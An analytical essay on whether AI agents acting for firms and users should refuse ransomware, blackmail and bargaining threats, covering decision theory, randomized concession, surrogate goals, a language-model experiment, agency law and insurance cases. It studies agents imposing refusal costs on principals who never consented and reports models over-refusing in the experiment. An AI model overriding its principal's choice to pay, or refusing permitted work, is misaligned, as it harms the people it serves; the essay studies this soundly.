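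Suppose one agent manages 10,000 firms like the small firm, and gangs attack 100 of them a year if the agent pays. The clients lose a total of $60 million a year. If the agent refuses and the attacks fall to 50, the clients lose $50 million. The 50 firms that escape an attack save $600,000 each, and the 50 that gangs still attack lose $400,000 more each than they would by paying. If the attacks fall only to 70, the clients lose $70 million, which leaves them poorer as a group than if the agent had paid.

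Deterrence can work even on gangs that don't know which agent a firm uses, provided enough firms use the same one. Say an attack costs a gang $50,000 to mount and the ransom is $200,000, so attacks make money if more than a quarter of victims pay. If half of all firms would pay, one more firm's refusal won't make attacks unprofitable. But if a provider that serves 60% of firms trains its agent to refuse, the share that pays falls to 20%, and attacks lose money. A provider with 30% of the market would reduce the share only to 35%. Gangs that couldn't pick out its clients would keep attacking, and those clients would suffer the consequences of refusing without being attacked any less.

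Clients who share a model also share its weaknesses. If a certain wording of the threat, or a certain price, makes the agent concede, a threatener who discovers this by rehearsing on the model can use it against every client. It is also hard for a provider to make a quiet exception for one desperate firm, because threateners could discover the exception in the same way and use it against the other clients.

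Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. This is an odd way for a person to think, but it is roughly what a provider does when it trains a model, so FDT seems somewhat less strange here.

Schwarz points out that FDT has no method for working out what else would change if the procedure gave a different output, including whether its answers to other problems would stay the same. A provider needs to know whether an agent that refuses the gang will also refuse the supplier's ultimatum, which may be only a hard bargain. The general question may have no philosophical answer, but the provider can test whether the two refusals go together by running the model on a few thousand variations of each case.

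### The threat that has already arrived

Schwarz objects that a victim who has already been threatened can no longer choose not to be, and this applies to the small firm too. He says the usual view among decision theorists is that people are sometimes better off if they are irrational and others know it. In his blackmail example, Donald would be safer if Stormy thought him reckless enough to refuse, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational once she has made her demand.

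Yudkowsky and Soares reply that under any theory of choice, an agent has to imagine things that can't happen. A program on an ordinary computer will give just one output, so when it compares paying with refusing, it must consider at least one option that it isn't going to take. This seems a fair defense against the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they control, but it doesn't establish that an agent should imagine the prediction changing along with its act.

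In reply to a reader of his essay, Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to compare the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them.

When an agent acts for someone else, each test suits a different party. A provider naturally looks at the average over all its clients, including those that gangs left alone. A firm that has received a ransom note compares what it will lose by paying with what it will lose by refusing. The provider and the firm have conflicting interests whichever comparison defines rationality, a question philosophers may never settle.

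Another reply to the objection is practical. If a provider trains its agent to refuse but lets it reconsider when it receives a threat, the provider has in effect adopted a policy of giving in. The reasons for giving in will be present every time, and anyone who tests the demand on the agent beforehand will find that it yields to them. A no-concession policy deters threats only if the agent keeps refusing even when refusal leads to harm.

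### Pride in place of a policy

The proud CDT agent that Schwarz proposes might refuse threats as steadfastly as an FDT agent, and Stormy cares only whether Donald would refuse, not why. It is less clear that pride would work as well in an agent that serves many principals.

Suppose the agent dislikes conceding as much as it would dislike its principal losing V dollars. It pays only when D + V is less than rL. If V is $500,000, it refuses the gang's demand for $200,000, since $700,000 is more than the $600,000 that payment can be expected to save. But a gang that learns this can ask for $90,000, and the agent will pay. A dislike of this size lowers the ransom but may not stop the threats. To rule out every payment, V has to be at least as large as rL, which varies from client to client. A provider could set V above the largest loss any client might face, but that would be a flat rule against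 paying, expressed as a preference.

Pride can also lead an agent to refuse when refusing does no good. The gang that attacks every vulnerable computer does so without predicting who will pay, so a policy of refusing would not have deterred it. An FDT agent and a CDT agent without pride would both pay, while a proud agent would refuse and let the firm lose the extra $400,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that one rule covers all these cases without special adjustments. But a provider can build pride, or something that works like it, without first solving the problem of what depends on a procedure's output.

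Schwarz says that if he were building an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. Such an agent sounds more attractive than a vengeful one, and the ordinary effects of payment would give it a reason to refuse. If it gave all its clients equal weight, it would count later attacks on any of them as a reason not to pay. But according to the argument from loyalty, an agent must not weigh its clients' interests this way.

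### When threateners commit themselves too

The threateners considered so far adapt to their targets. A threatener can instead announce a fixed policy of attacking everyone, however they are likely to respond, and hope that this makes refusal pointless. This table shows the results for the earlier figures, with an attack costing $50,000 to mount.

| | Gang attacks only firms it expects to pay | Gang attacks every firm |
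|---|---|---|
| Firm's policy is to pay | Firm loses $600,000, gang gains $150,000 | Firm loses $600,000, gang gains $150,000 |
| Firm's policy is to refuse | No attack, and neither loses anything | Firm loses $1,000,000, gang loses $50,000 |

Two outcomes are stable. If the gang attacks only targets likely to pay, the firm should refuse, and the gang then has no reason to start attacking refusers. If the gang attacks everyone, whether or not they are likely to pay, the firm should pay, and the gang again has no reason to change. Which outcome occurs may depend on which side first commits to a policy and convinces the other that it will keep to it.

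This gives each side a motive to commit early, before it has learned much about the other. Researchers call this a commitment race. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, they end up in the bottom right of the table, where the gang carries out its threat and the firm loses everything at stake. Both would have preferred almost any other outcome.

Kreps and Wilson found something similar in a second version of their game, in which a single rival returns repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. Neither side is sure what the other prefers. Both may fight, each hoping the other will give up first, even when it is virtually certain at the outset that both will lose money in the short run. The manufacturer and its supplier are in this position, and so is a ransomware gang that wants future victims to believe its threats.

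AI agents may make the problem worse, because it is easy to give a program a rule it won't reconsider. The supplier might deliberately send an agent with no authority to accept less than the new price. If the manufacturer's agent never gives in to ultimatums, deliveries stop.

The more common committed threateners are, the weaker the case for refusal. Let f be the share of threateners who ignore the target's policy, and suppose that the rest predict it perfectly and leave refusers alone. Then a_R/a_P equals f. Refusing is the better policy as long as f is below 0.6 for the small firm, 1/9 for Donald, and 1/1000 for the victim of Mechanical Blackmail. So even a small share of committed threateners is enough to make refusing the worse policy when the harm is enormous and a small payment would reliably prevent it.

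Stubbornly attacking everyone costs a gang money too, because it loses $50,000 on each refuser. It makes $150,000 on each payer, so it stays in business only while more than a quarter of its victims pay. If fewer pay, the gang has to give up its policy or go broke. A refuser whom nobody threatens pays nothing to keep up her policy. A long contest between profit-seeking gangs and a widely used agent that refuses therefore favors the agent. The agent doesn't have this advantage against someone who can afford to lose money or who would enjoy doing the harm.

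Even though the firm has far more to lose than the gang in any single clash, the agent has reason not to make an exception for threateners who really would attack regardless of its policy. If it did, every threatener would try to look like one of them, and some would become one. An agent reading a ransom note can't easily tell a gang that never considered its victims' policies from one that ignores them in order to profit from the exception.

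Two agents can also reach a deadlock when neither intends a threat. Suppose the supplier's costs have risen and its agent thinks a 10% price increase is fair, while the manufacturer's agent thinks anything over 5% is extortion. If each has a rule against giving in to unreasonable demands, each will treat the other's position as a threat and hold firm. The production line stops, although the owners of both companies would have agreed to 7%.

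## Policies between paying and refusing: chance refusals and surrogate goals

The supplier and the manufacturer reach a deadlock because each agent always refuses what it considers unfair. An agent could instead sometimes accept unfair demands, but rarely enough that nobody profits by making them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed such a rule for bargaining, and Mikhail Samin has written it up and extended it to threats.

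### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Yudkowsky's example is a version of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 12 units between himself and a second player. If she rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose she thinks 6:6 is fair. If she accepts every offer, he will keep 11 and leave her 1. If she rejects every offer below 6, he can't gain by making one, but if he makes one anyway, she gets nothing too.

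Under Yudkowsky's rule, if the proposer offers to keep 7 units and give her 5, she accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. He then gets slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 on average, so he would do better to offer an even split. If he tries to keep 8, she accepts with a probability somewhat further below 6/8, so he loses more by asking for more. She still averages almost 4.3 units when he offers her 5.

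The rule is useful when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the supplier would make $500,000 from the contract at a 5% price increase and $600,000 at 10%. The manufacturer's agent thinks 5% is fair, so it accepts 10% with probability just below 5/6. A supplier that would settle for 5% gains nothing by demanding more. But if its costs really have risen and it won't take less than 10%, the companies still reach a deal about five times in six.

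### How often an agent can concede to a threat

A threatener who makes no threat gets nothing, so the agent has to keep his average gain from threatening at zero or below. Let G be what he gains from a concession, k what it costs him to carry out the threat, and s what it costs him to prepare it. If the agent concedes with probability p, and he always carries out the threat when it refuses, his average gain is

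pG − (1 − p)k − s

This is zero or less when

p ≤ (k + s) / (G + k)

Suppose a gang demands $200,000, spends $10,000 preparing the attack and would spend another $20,000 carrying out the threat if the agent refuses. The gang breaks even if the agent concedes with probability $30,000 / $220,000, or about 14%. If the agent concedes 13% of the time, the gang loses an average of $1,400 on each attempt.

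*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) treats each attack as a lottery ticket, which is the same condition with k set to zero. The paper cites research by the security company Kaspersky Labs, which found that 56% of ransomware victims paid. At that rate, a $200,000 demand brings in $112,000 on average, which leaves the gang a large profit after costs.

The limit varies enormously from one kind of threat to another, as these illustrative figures show.

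| Threat | G | k | s | Highest safe chance of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | none | 99.9% |
| Supplier's ultimatum | $100,000 | $500,000 | none | 83% |
| Ransomware attack | $200,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 14% |
| Private photographs | $2,000 | $1 | $5 | 0.3% |
| Leak of data the gang already holds | $200,000 | $100 | already spent | 0.05% |

In Mechanical Blackmail, where carrying out the threat ruins the blackmailer too, the victim can pay 999 times in 1,000. The blackmailer then loses a dollar on average, because one refusal costs her slightly more than she gains from 999 payments. If she makes the threat anyway, the victim loses about $2,000 on average, while someone who always refuses would lose $1,000,000. In the supplier's ultimatum, the supplier risks a $500,000 profit to gain another $100,000, so it breaks even if its demand is accepted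 5/6 of the time, as before.

Conceding at random protects victims much less when attackers lose little by carrying out their threats. A gang loses almost nothing by publishing a file, so an agent facing a data leak has to refuse nearly every time to deter it. The gang may even benefit from publishing, because the next victim will take its threats seriously. If that benefit exceeds the cost of preparing and carrying out the threat, the gang profits even from victims who never pay, and even an agent that always refuses will not deter it.

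The agent also needs to know the threatener's costs. If it thinks that carrying out the threat would cost the gang $20,000 when the true figure is $2,000, a 13% chance of conceding gives the gang an average profit of about $14,000. An agent that knows nothing about these costs should refuse. Agents should also allow for bluffing. A gang that never carries out its threats saves k, so the limit on the chance of conceding falls to s/G, or 5% on the ransomware figures.

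The threatener must not be able to predict the random draw. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail predicts her victim perfectly, and if she could also predict the random number, she would start her program only when the number would lead the victim to pay. An AI agent should therefore use a source of randomness that outsiders can't reproduce. A gang that rehearses its demand on a copy of the model would then learn how likely the agent is to pay, but not whether it will pay when the real demand is made.

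### Repeated demands

The rule works badly if the threatener can try again. In the ultimatum game, if the second player judges each offer separately, the first player can ask for 11 units and get them with a probability just under 6/11, so this demand alone is worth almost 6 units to him on average. If she refuses, he offers an even split and she accepts. Opening with the demand for 11 therefore earns him about 8.7 units on average.

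A gang that sends the same demand five times to an agent with a 13% chance of conceding each time has an even chance of getting paid at least once. The agent can prevent this by making one random draw for the whole dispute and keeping to the result. The result has to be recorded somewhere that outlasts the conversation, or the gang can get a new draw by starting a new conversation.

If the gang fails to get $200,000, it might also try asking for $100,000, for which the limit is 25%. If the agent makes a new draw, the two attempts together can be profitable even though neither would be on its own. To prevent this, the agent must refuse the lower demand too. It then gives up the savings from haggling, and it may turn away a supplier who returns with a better offer because its costs have fallen. The agent could haggle first and draw only on the final offer, but the threatener decides which offer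 to call final.

### A lottery over the principal's loss

Once a threat arrives, a 13% chance of conceding gives the small firm an expected loss of $948,000, compared with $1,000,000 if it refuses and $600,000 if it pays. If the firm would otherwise never concede, it has good reason to prefer the 13% policy, which deters the same profit-seeking gangs and sometimes avoids the larger loss when other gangs threaten it.

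Losing the business to a random number may still be hard to accept. People often think it fair to draw lots for something they can't share, such as a kidney that two equally sick patients need. But the agent could pay the ransom for every client that wanted it to, and it leaves some of them to suffer only because their losses discourage other threats.

The owner will probably want to pay even if the draw results in refusal. If she can overrule the agent, the lottery deters threats no better than a no-concession policy that the agent is free to reconsider. She would therefore have to agree to the lottery beforehand and also give up the right to overrule a refusal, which is much more to ask than agreement alone.

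### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal is meant to make refusal harmless to the principal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the center. Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

In the earlier example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Suppose that before she makes any threat, Bob gives his agent an extra goal, so that it minds Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the advertisements. Bob then makes sure Alice knows about the goal and believes the agent really has it. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will give in as often as it would have to the original threat.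 If it refuses, she burns her $100 and Bob loses nothing.

Alice is no worse off, because p, G, k and s all stay the same in the formula for her average gain. She succeeds just as often and loses the same $100 when she fails. In contrast, a no-concession policy protects Bob only by making Alice less likely to succeed, which gives her a reason to look for ways around it.

The benefit to Bob could be very large. Suppose an agent without a surrogate goal would give in to half of the ransom demands made to the small firm. Each demand would then cost the firm $800,000 on average, counting both ransoms and the losses from refusing. If gangs threatened only to burn money, the firm would lose only the $200,000 ransom half of the time, or $100,000 per demand on average.

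But the agent still pays real money to prevent something that wouldn't hurt its principal, so a principal who has received a threat will wish that her agent would refuse. This reverses the usual complaint about commitments, which is that a threatened principal may wish her agent would pay despite its no-concession policy.

If the two threats are equally effective, Alice has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another solution: making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But a threatener who never noticed the surrogate would then face an agent that refuses more often, and the principal would suffer for it.

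Bob may also misjudge which threat Alice prefers, since he doesn't know exactly how burdensome each would be for her. To be fairly confident that she will choose the surrogate, he has to make threatening it more attractive to her, which strengthens her bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this uncertainty and finds that Bob can't make his loss of bargaining power arbitrarily small while keeping it highly likely that she will threaten the surrogate. In some circumstances he would do better without a surrogate goal.

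### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced these improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which considers people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people agree to give their representatives different goals from their own, or to restrict what the representatives can do. They can do this without agreeing on how the game would otherwise have ended, which is usually what they disagree about.

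*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, they each lose 9. If both swerve, they each get 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and her nothing. She would never do this, because swerving is always better for her.

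The players can improve this game by first playing a symbolic version. They commit to real moves and payments for each possible result, then write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. If he writes "dare" and she writes "swerve", she concedes in the real game and he pays her 3 of his 8. He gets 5, as before, but she gets 3 instead of 1. If both write "dare", they use a lottery that leaves each with an average loss of 2 rather than 9. Both get more if they both swerve. For each player, the new payoffs are half the old ones plus 2.5, so neither has a reason to play differently, and no result is worse for either.

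Another approach keeps the original strategies and changes only what happens when they clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each party acts through a program that can respond to the other's program. If the programs would otherwise reach a bad outcome, they renegotiate to reach one that is better for both parties. Neither party needs a new goal.

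All of these arrangements depend on trust. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that proving an agent has an altered goal seems to require a clear view of how it makes decisions. They prefer promises that outsiders can check afterward from what the parties did, because courts or concern for reputation can enforce them. The symbolic game works this way, since anyone can compare the pieces of paper with the moves that followed.

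Making carried-out threats less harmful can also encourage recklessness. If Bob knows that refusal won't harm him, he has a motive to make his agent refuse more often, and Alice then has no reason to accept the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to participate only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the parties adopt them before any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal doesn't want Alice to burn her money, so it has a reason not to bargain too aggressively. If Bob fixes the agent's demands first, knowing that the surrogate will follow, he has no such reason.

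The parties may also disagree about which of several improvements to use. In tests on randomly generated two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between the players made improvements by symbolic games much more common. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could argue about how to divide the gains. Changing the representatives' goals tended to leave disagreements that were easier to resolve.

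### An experiment with language models

A surrogate goal requires an agent to react to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, using 101 scenarios that they generated with GPT-4 and then checked and corrected by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumors about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also includes a pointless threat, such as spending the money to bake pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

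They compared four methods. The simplest was a single prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was a three-step procedure in which the model checks whether the text contains a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version. Each step runs in a separate context, so the last step includes no information that the original threat was harmless. The third method used the same steps but fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to do the rewriting. The fourth fine-tuned the model to respond directly to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.

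The researchers measured success by sampling each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. They squared the difference between its rate for surrogate threats under the new method and its original rate for ordinary threats, then averaged the squares across scenarios. A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points. The error estimates include a correction for sampling noise, which can make them negative when the true error is small.

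| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, model answers at once | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10% |
| Single prompt, model reasons first | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% |
| Direct fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was using it as a threat. A good surrogate goal shouldn't affect an agent's responses to these, or the agent might waste its principal's money on keeping strangers' money from burning. The three-step method did best here because it leaves any text without a surrogate threat unchanged. Both it and direct fine-tuning also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, with error estimates below zero.

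The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but GPT-4 did about as well as before. The three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. With that method, however, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers used models that are now more than two years old: a version of GPT-3.5 they fine-tuned in April 2024 and a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better, so the sizes of the errors may no longer be informative. The advantage of hiding the surrogate from the model when it decides is more likely to last, since even a very capable model might refuse more often if it knew refusal was harmless.

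The experiment also needed models that sometimes gave in. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote detailed instructions to correct both problems. They tested only the target's side, not whether a real threatener would choose to burn money.

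### Surrogate goals in the three cases

A ransomware gang seems unlikely to cooperate with the small firm's surrogate goal. Many gangs would never hear of it, and the rest would have little reason to believe in it, because they know that the owner would rather not pay to stop them from burning money and can probably overrule her agent. A gang that has already locked the files also has a much stronger threat available. The surrogate goal would help only if the gang learned about it before attacking and left the real files alone.

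The supplier and the manufacturer have a better chance. They know each other, have lawyers, and could let an auditor inspect both agents. They might also agree to a symbolic negotiation, with deliveries continuing whatever happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper describes a way to do this with an outside investor. If the symbolic negotiation ends in deadlock, the companies keep trading but pay the investor what they save by avoiding a real stoppage. Each company ends up as badly off as the stoppage would have left it, so its agent has no reason to bargain differently. In return, the investor pays them a fixed sum beforehand, which they keep whether or not the talks succeed.

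In the case of the private photographs, the surrogate could make things worse. Publishing the pictures costs the stranger about a dollar, so the assistant would have to treat a threat to burn a dollar as seriously as a threat to publish them. Even people without the photographs could make that threat, so the assistant would have to take it seriously only from someone who could prove he had them. But such a person might want to humiliate the user as well as get her money, in which case burning a dollar wouldn't satisfy him.

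## Who may decide that a principal bears the cost of refusal

In the earlier example of an agent that serves 10,000 firms, refusing every ransom cuts the attacks on them from 100 a year to 50. That saves the firms $10 million a year in total, but each of the 50 firms that gangs still attack loses $400,000 more than it would by paying.

No one is entitled to impose that cost on the 50 merely because the total loss is smaller. Each owner could accept it for her own firm, before any threat or after reading the ransom note. An employer or a board could accept it on behalf of staff or customers. Or the provider could decide for everyone, by training the model to refuse or adding a clause to its terms of service.

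### Consent before anyone is threatened

Consent is easiest to get while nobody knows which firms the gangs will attack. If the agent pays, each firm has a 1% chance of being attacked in a given year and an average yearly cost of $6,000. If the agent refuses, the chance falls to 0.5% and the average yearly cost to $5,000. An owner who understood these figures, chose refusal and was then attacked could hardly blame the agent for doing as she had asked.

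But the principal might reasonably care about more than the average, especially if losing $1,000,000 would put her out of business. If her agent refuses to pay, she faces that loss in every attack. If it pays, she faces the loss only when payment fails, though she then loses the ransom too. Suppose an agent that pays is attacked twice as often, and payment fails 40% of the time. Her chance of ruin is then 0.4% a year if the agent pays and 0.5% if it refuses. She could sensibly prefer an agent that pays, even though it costs her $1,000 a year more on average.

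Firms also differ in how much they lose by refusing. The hospital described earlier stands to lose $10 million, and a $200,000 payment would avert that loss 95% of the time. Even if refusal halves attacks on the hospital too, the hospital still loses far more by refusing than by paying.

| | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Small firm's average yearly cost | $6,000 | $5,000 |
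| Small firm's chance of losing $1,000,000 or more | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Hospital's average yearly cost | $7,000 | $50,000 |

A provider therefore can't assume that everyone it serves would have agreed to refuse. It could instead let them choose between a version of the agent that pays and one that refuses. If gangs can tell which version a firm uses, a firm that chooses refusal is itself protected, so many owners will choose it for their own benefit.

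If gangs can't tell the versions apart, a firm's choice has almost no effect on its own chance of being attacked. Each owner then does best if her agent pays and everyone else's refuses. Once enough owners notice this, few will choose refusal, and the deterrence disappears. The provider could prevent this by making refusal compulsory or by publishing a list of the firms that have chosen to refuse. A list seems much better, because it lets the provider deter attacks without forcing any firm to refuse. Gangs may turn to the firms that aren't on the list, but those firms can join it.

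### Authority in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, defines an agent as someone who acts on a principal's behalf and subject to her control. The agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to him that she wants him to do so.

Under this definition, authority comes from the principal. A provider doesn't learn what the owner of the small firm wants by training a model to refuse threats, so the training can't supply her authority. She could supply it herself, for example by choosing the version of the agent that refuses threats.

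More often the principal will have conveyed nothing about ransoms, and the agent will have to interpret instructions she gave for other purposes. Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, quotes the Restatement's rule that authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent doesn't know what she meant, he should read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty to her.

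The small firm's agent has authority to make routine payments, but it shouldn't pay for a decryption key on that basis. Few owners who let an agent pay the electricity bill would expect it to send $200,000 to criminals, even if the payment is arguably incidental to keeping the firm's systems running.

However, an agent without authority to pay may also lack authority to refuse for good. It can leave the demand unanswered for a few hours while it tries to reach the owner, and she can still pay afterward. If it tells the gang that the firm will never pay, or deletes the note, it may take that choice away from her. Without instructions, it should keep both options open for as long as it can.

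These rules apply to software only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook chapter on agency law that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. The small firm can't sue the program for exceeding its authority, and would have to claim against the provider or whoever set the program up.

### What lawyers leave to their clients

Lawyers often negotiate for people who will suffer if the negotiation fails. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024) reprints, require a lawyer to abide by the client's decision on whether to settle. The client can accept an offer even if the lawyer thinks that it is insulting or that accepting it will encourage more lawsuits.

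Lawyers have more freedom over tactics, because clients normally defer to their skill. But they usually let the client decide how much to spend on a case and how much weight to give to harm it might do to other people. By that standard, the owner of the small firm decides how much to sacrifice so that gangs leave other firms alone, even if the agent understands deterrence better than she does.

The Model Rules let a client decide in advance. A lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client unless the client has already indicated that the offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to accept or reject it. The owner could likewise tell her agent to reject every ransom demand, only those over $100,000, or only those that concern stolen data. A no-concession policy that she chooses for herself is consistent with how lawyers treat clients.

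The rules are stricter when one lawyer negotiates a single settlement for several clients. Each client must consent in writing after learning its terms, including what the others will receive or pay. Otherwise the lawyer could get a better deal for some clients by accepting a worse one for the rest.

This makes large settlements difficult. A lawyer with 1,000 clients may struggle to inform them all, and if each can veto the deal, one client can block it for the others. Some critics would therefore let clients agree at the outset to accept whatever the lawyer or a majority decides. The New York City Bar Association's *Aggregate Settlements* (2009) rejects both arrangements, as most courts and ethics committees had done.

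The committee thought protecting clients from inadequate settlements and unfair divisions of the money mattered more than convenience. It also doubted that advance consent could be informed. Before anyone has made an offer, the lawyer usually knows too little to explain what the client would be giving up.

Views differ on when a majority of clients may decide for the rest. The Colorado Bar Association allows a lawyer to draft an agreement under which a majority will decide whether to settle, provided each client understands the risks and consents. But the rule on group settlements still applies when an offer arrives, so the earlier agreement may have little effect. Morgan (2012) sympathized with the practical concerns behind a proposed new approach to such settlements but concluded that it protected clients too weakly.

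A provider that asked 10,000 firms to give up their say over future ransom demands would be acting much like a lawyer who asked his clients to waive their votes on a settlement. But the clients lose little by waiting to see the offer, whereas a firm that waits to see the ransom note before deciding has no policy that could deter attackers. The provider can also describe the risk fairly well beforehand by giving the usual size of demands, the likely loss and the chance of attack.

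A refusal policy can't describe every threat. An owner who agreed to refuse ransoms for locked invoices may not have been thinking about her daughter's medical records, which are on the same server. Her consent should therefore cover only stated kinds of threat and losses up to a stated amount, and the agent should ask her about anything else. Threateners might then design threats that fall outside the policy, but signing a broader one wouldn't mean she had agreed to bear losses from threats she never considered.

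Advance consent also has to hold when the owner regrets it. Under a comment to the Model Rules, a client may revoke advance authority at any time, and her lawyer can't rely on it if circumstances have materially changed. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* include the same comment. Under the Restatement, too, authority ends when the principal revokes it or when the agent should conclude that she no longer assents. An owner is most likely to revoke her consent just after a ransom note arrives, and a gang that expects this won't be deterred. A provider could make revocation take effect only after 30 days, so that it applied to later threats but not the current one. By the standards of agency law, however, the agent would be acting without authority during those 30 days. The delay would also bind only the agent, so the owner could still find another way to pay.

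### Insurers who refuse at the customer's expense

Liability insurers have faced a similar problem for decades. When someone sues a policyholder, the insurer decides whether to settle. The policy pays only up to a limit, so if the insurer refuses a reasonable offer and loses at trial, the policyholder owes any amount above that limit.

Percy Sloan, driving a truck, struck a couple, the Comunales, in a crosswalk. His insurer, Traders, denied that his policy covered the accident. During the trial the Comunales offered to settle for $4,000, which Sloan couldn't afford. His policy covered up to $10,000 for each injured person, but Traders refused to settle, and the jury awarded Mr. Comunale $25,000. Chief Justice Gibson, writing for the Supreme Court of California in *Comunale v. Traders & General Ins. Co.* (1958), held Traders liable for the whole $25,000. An insurer deciding whether to settle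 must give the policyholder's interest at least as much weight as its own.

The policy let Traders make any settlement it considered expedient, and nothing in it expressly required the company to settle. The court based the duty to settle on the good faith that every contract requires. The Supreme Court of California later said the duty applies whenever a judgment above the policy limit is substantially likely. If courts recognized a similar duty for providers of AI agents, a provider probably couldn't escape it just by writing in its terms of service that the agent may respond to demands in any way.

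In *Crisci*, the insurer, Security, had a more obvious reason to gamble. Rosina Crisci owned an apartment building where a step gave way under a tenant, June DiMare, who was left hanging 15 feet above the ground and developed a severe psychosis. Mrs. Crisci's policy covered $10,000. Security's lawyer and claims manager both thought a jury would award at least $100,000 if it blamed the fall for the psychosis. The DiMares eventually offered to settle for $10,000, but Security would pay only $3,000, for the physical injuries. It also rejected a $9,000 demand when Mrs. Crisci had offered to contribute $2,500.

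Legal costs aside, Security had little to lose by going to trial instead of accepting the $10,000 settlement offer, because it would owe no more than $10,000 if it lost. Mrs. Crisci stood to lose at least $90,000. An insurer responsible for the whole award would have accepted the offer if it thought the chance of a $100,000 verdict was above 10%. A psychiatrist had told Security that among 24 psychiatrists it could find 12 to support each side.

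In *Crisci v. Security Ins. Co* (Justice Peters, 1967), a jury had awarded the DiMares $101,000 against Mrs. Crisci, a 70-year-old widow. Her insurer, Security, paid $10,000, and she became destitute. Her health declined and she attempted suicide. The court upheld awards to her of $91,000 for the unpaid part of the judgment and $25,000 for mental suffering. It asked whether a prudent insurer would have accepted the settlement offer if its policy had no limit, which meant that Security had to decide as though all the money at risk were its own.

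#### Applying the test to ransoms

An AI provider may have even less at stake than Security did, since it may lose nothing when a firm's files stay locked. If it had to bear the losses itself, its choice would depend on whose losses they were. It would pay if it bore only the losses of the firm that has just received a ransom note, but it would refuse if it bore those of all 10,000 firms.

The California cases don't settle which comparison to use. Traders refused because it thought the policy didn't cover the accident, and Security refused because it thought Mrs. DiMare would lose on the mental illness claim. Neither was trying to discourage future lawsuits, so the courts had no need to decide how much the interests of other policyholders might count. The duty to consider the policyholder's interest still suggests that the provider should start with the interest of the firm under attack.

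In *Crisci*, an outside party proposed a simpler rule, under which an insurer that rejects any offer within the policy limit must pay the whole judgment. Peters saw considerable justice in this rule, because the insurer that hopes to gain from refusing would also bear the loss if it was wrong. The court didn't need the rule to decide the case, so it did not decide whether to adopt it.

A provider could adopt something like it voluntarily. The provider would refuse every ransom and pay each of the 50 firms the $400,000 that refusing had cost it. The payments would total $20 million, or $2,000 for each of the 10,000 firms, which the provider could collect as a yearly fee. Including the fee, a firm would still pay only $5,000 a year on average. No firm would lose much more by refusing than it would have lost on average by paying, and even the firm that couldn't survive a $1,000,000 loss might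 agree to join.

The provider would also have a reason to find out whether refusal works. If attacks fell only to 70 a year, it would owe $28 million after collecting $20 million, and might soon change the policy. And it would have to charge the hospital $46,500 a year, because compensation after an attack would be $9.3 million. The hospital would probably leave, because it would be better off with an agent that pays.

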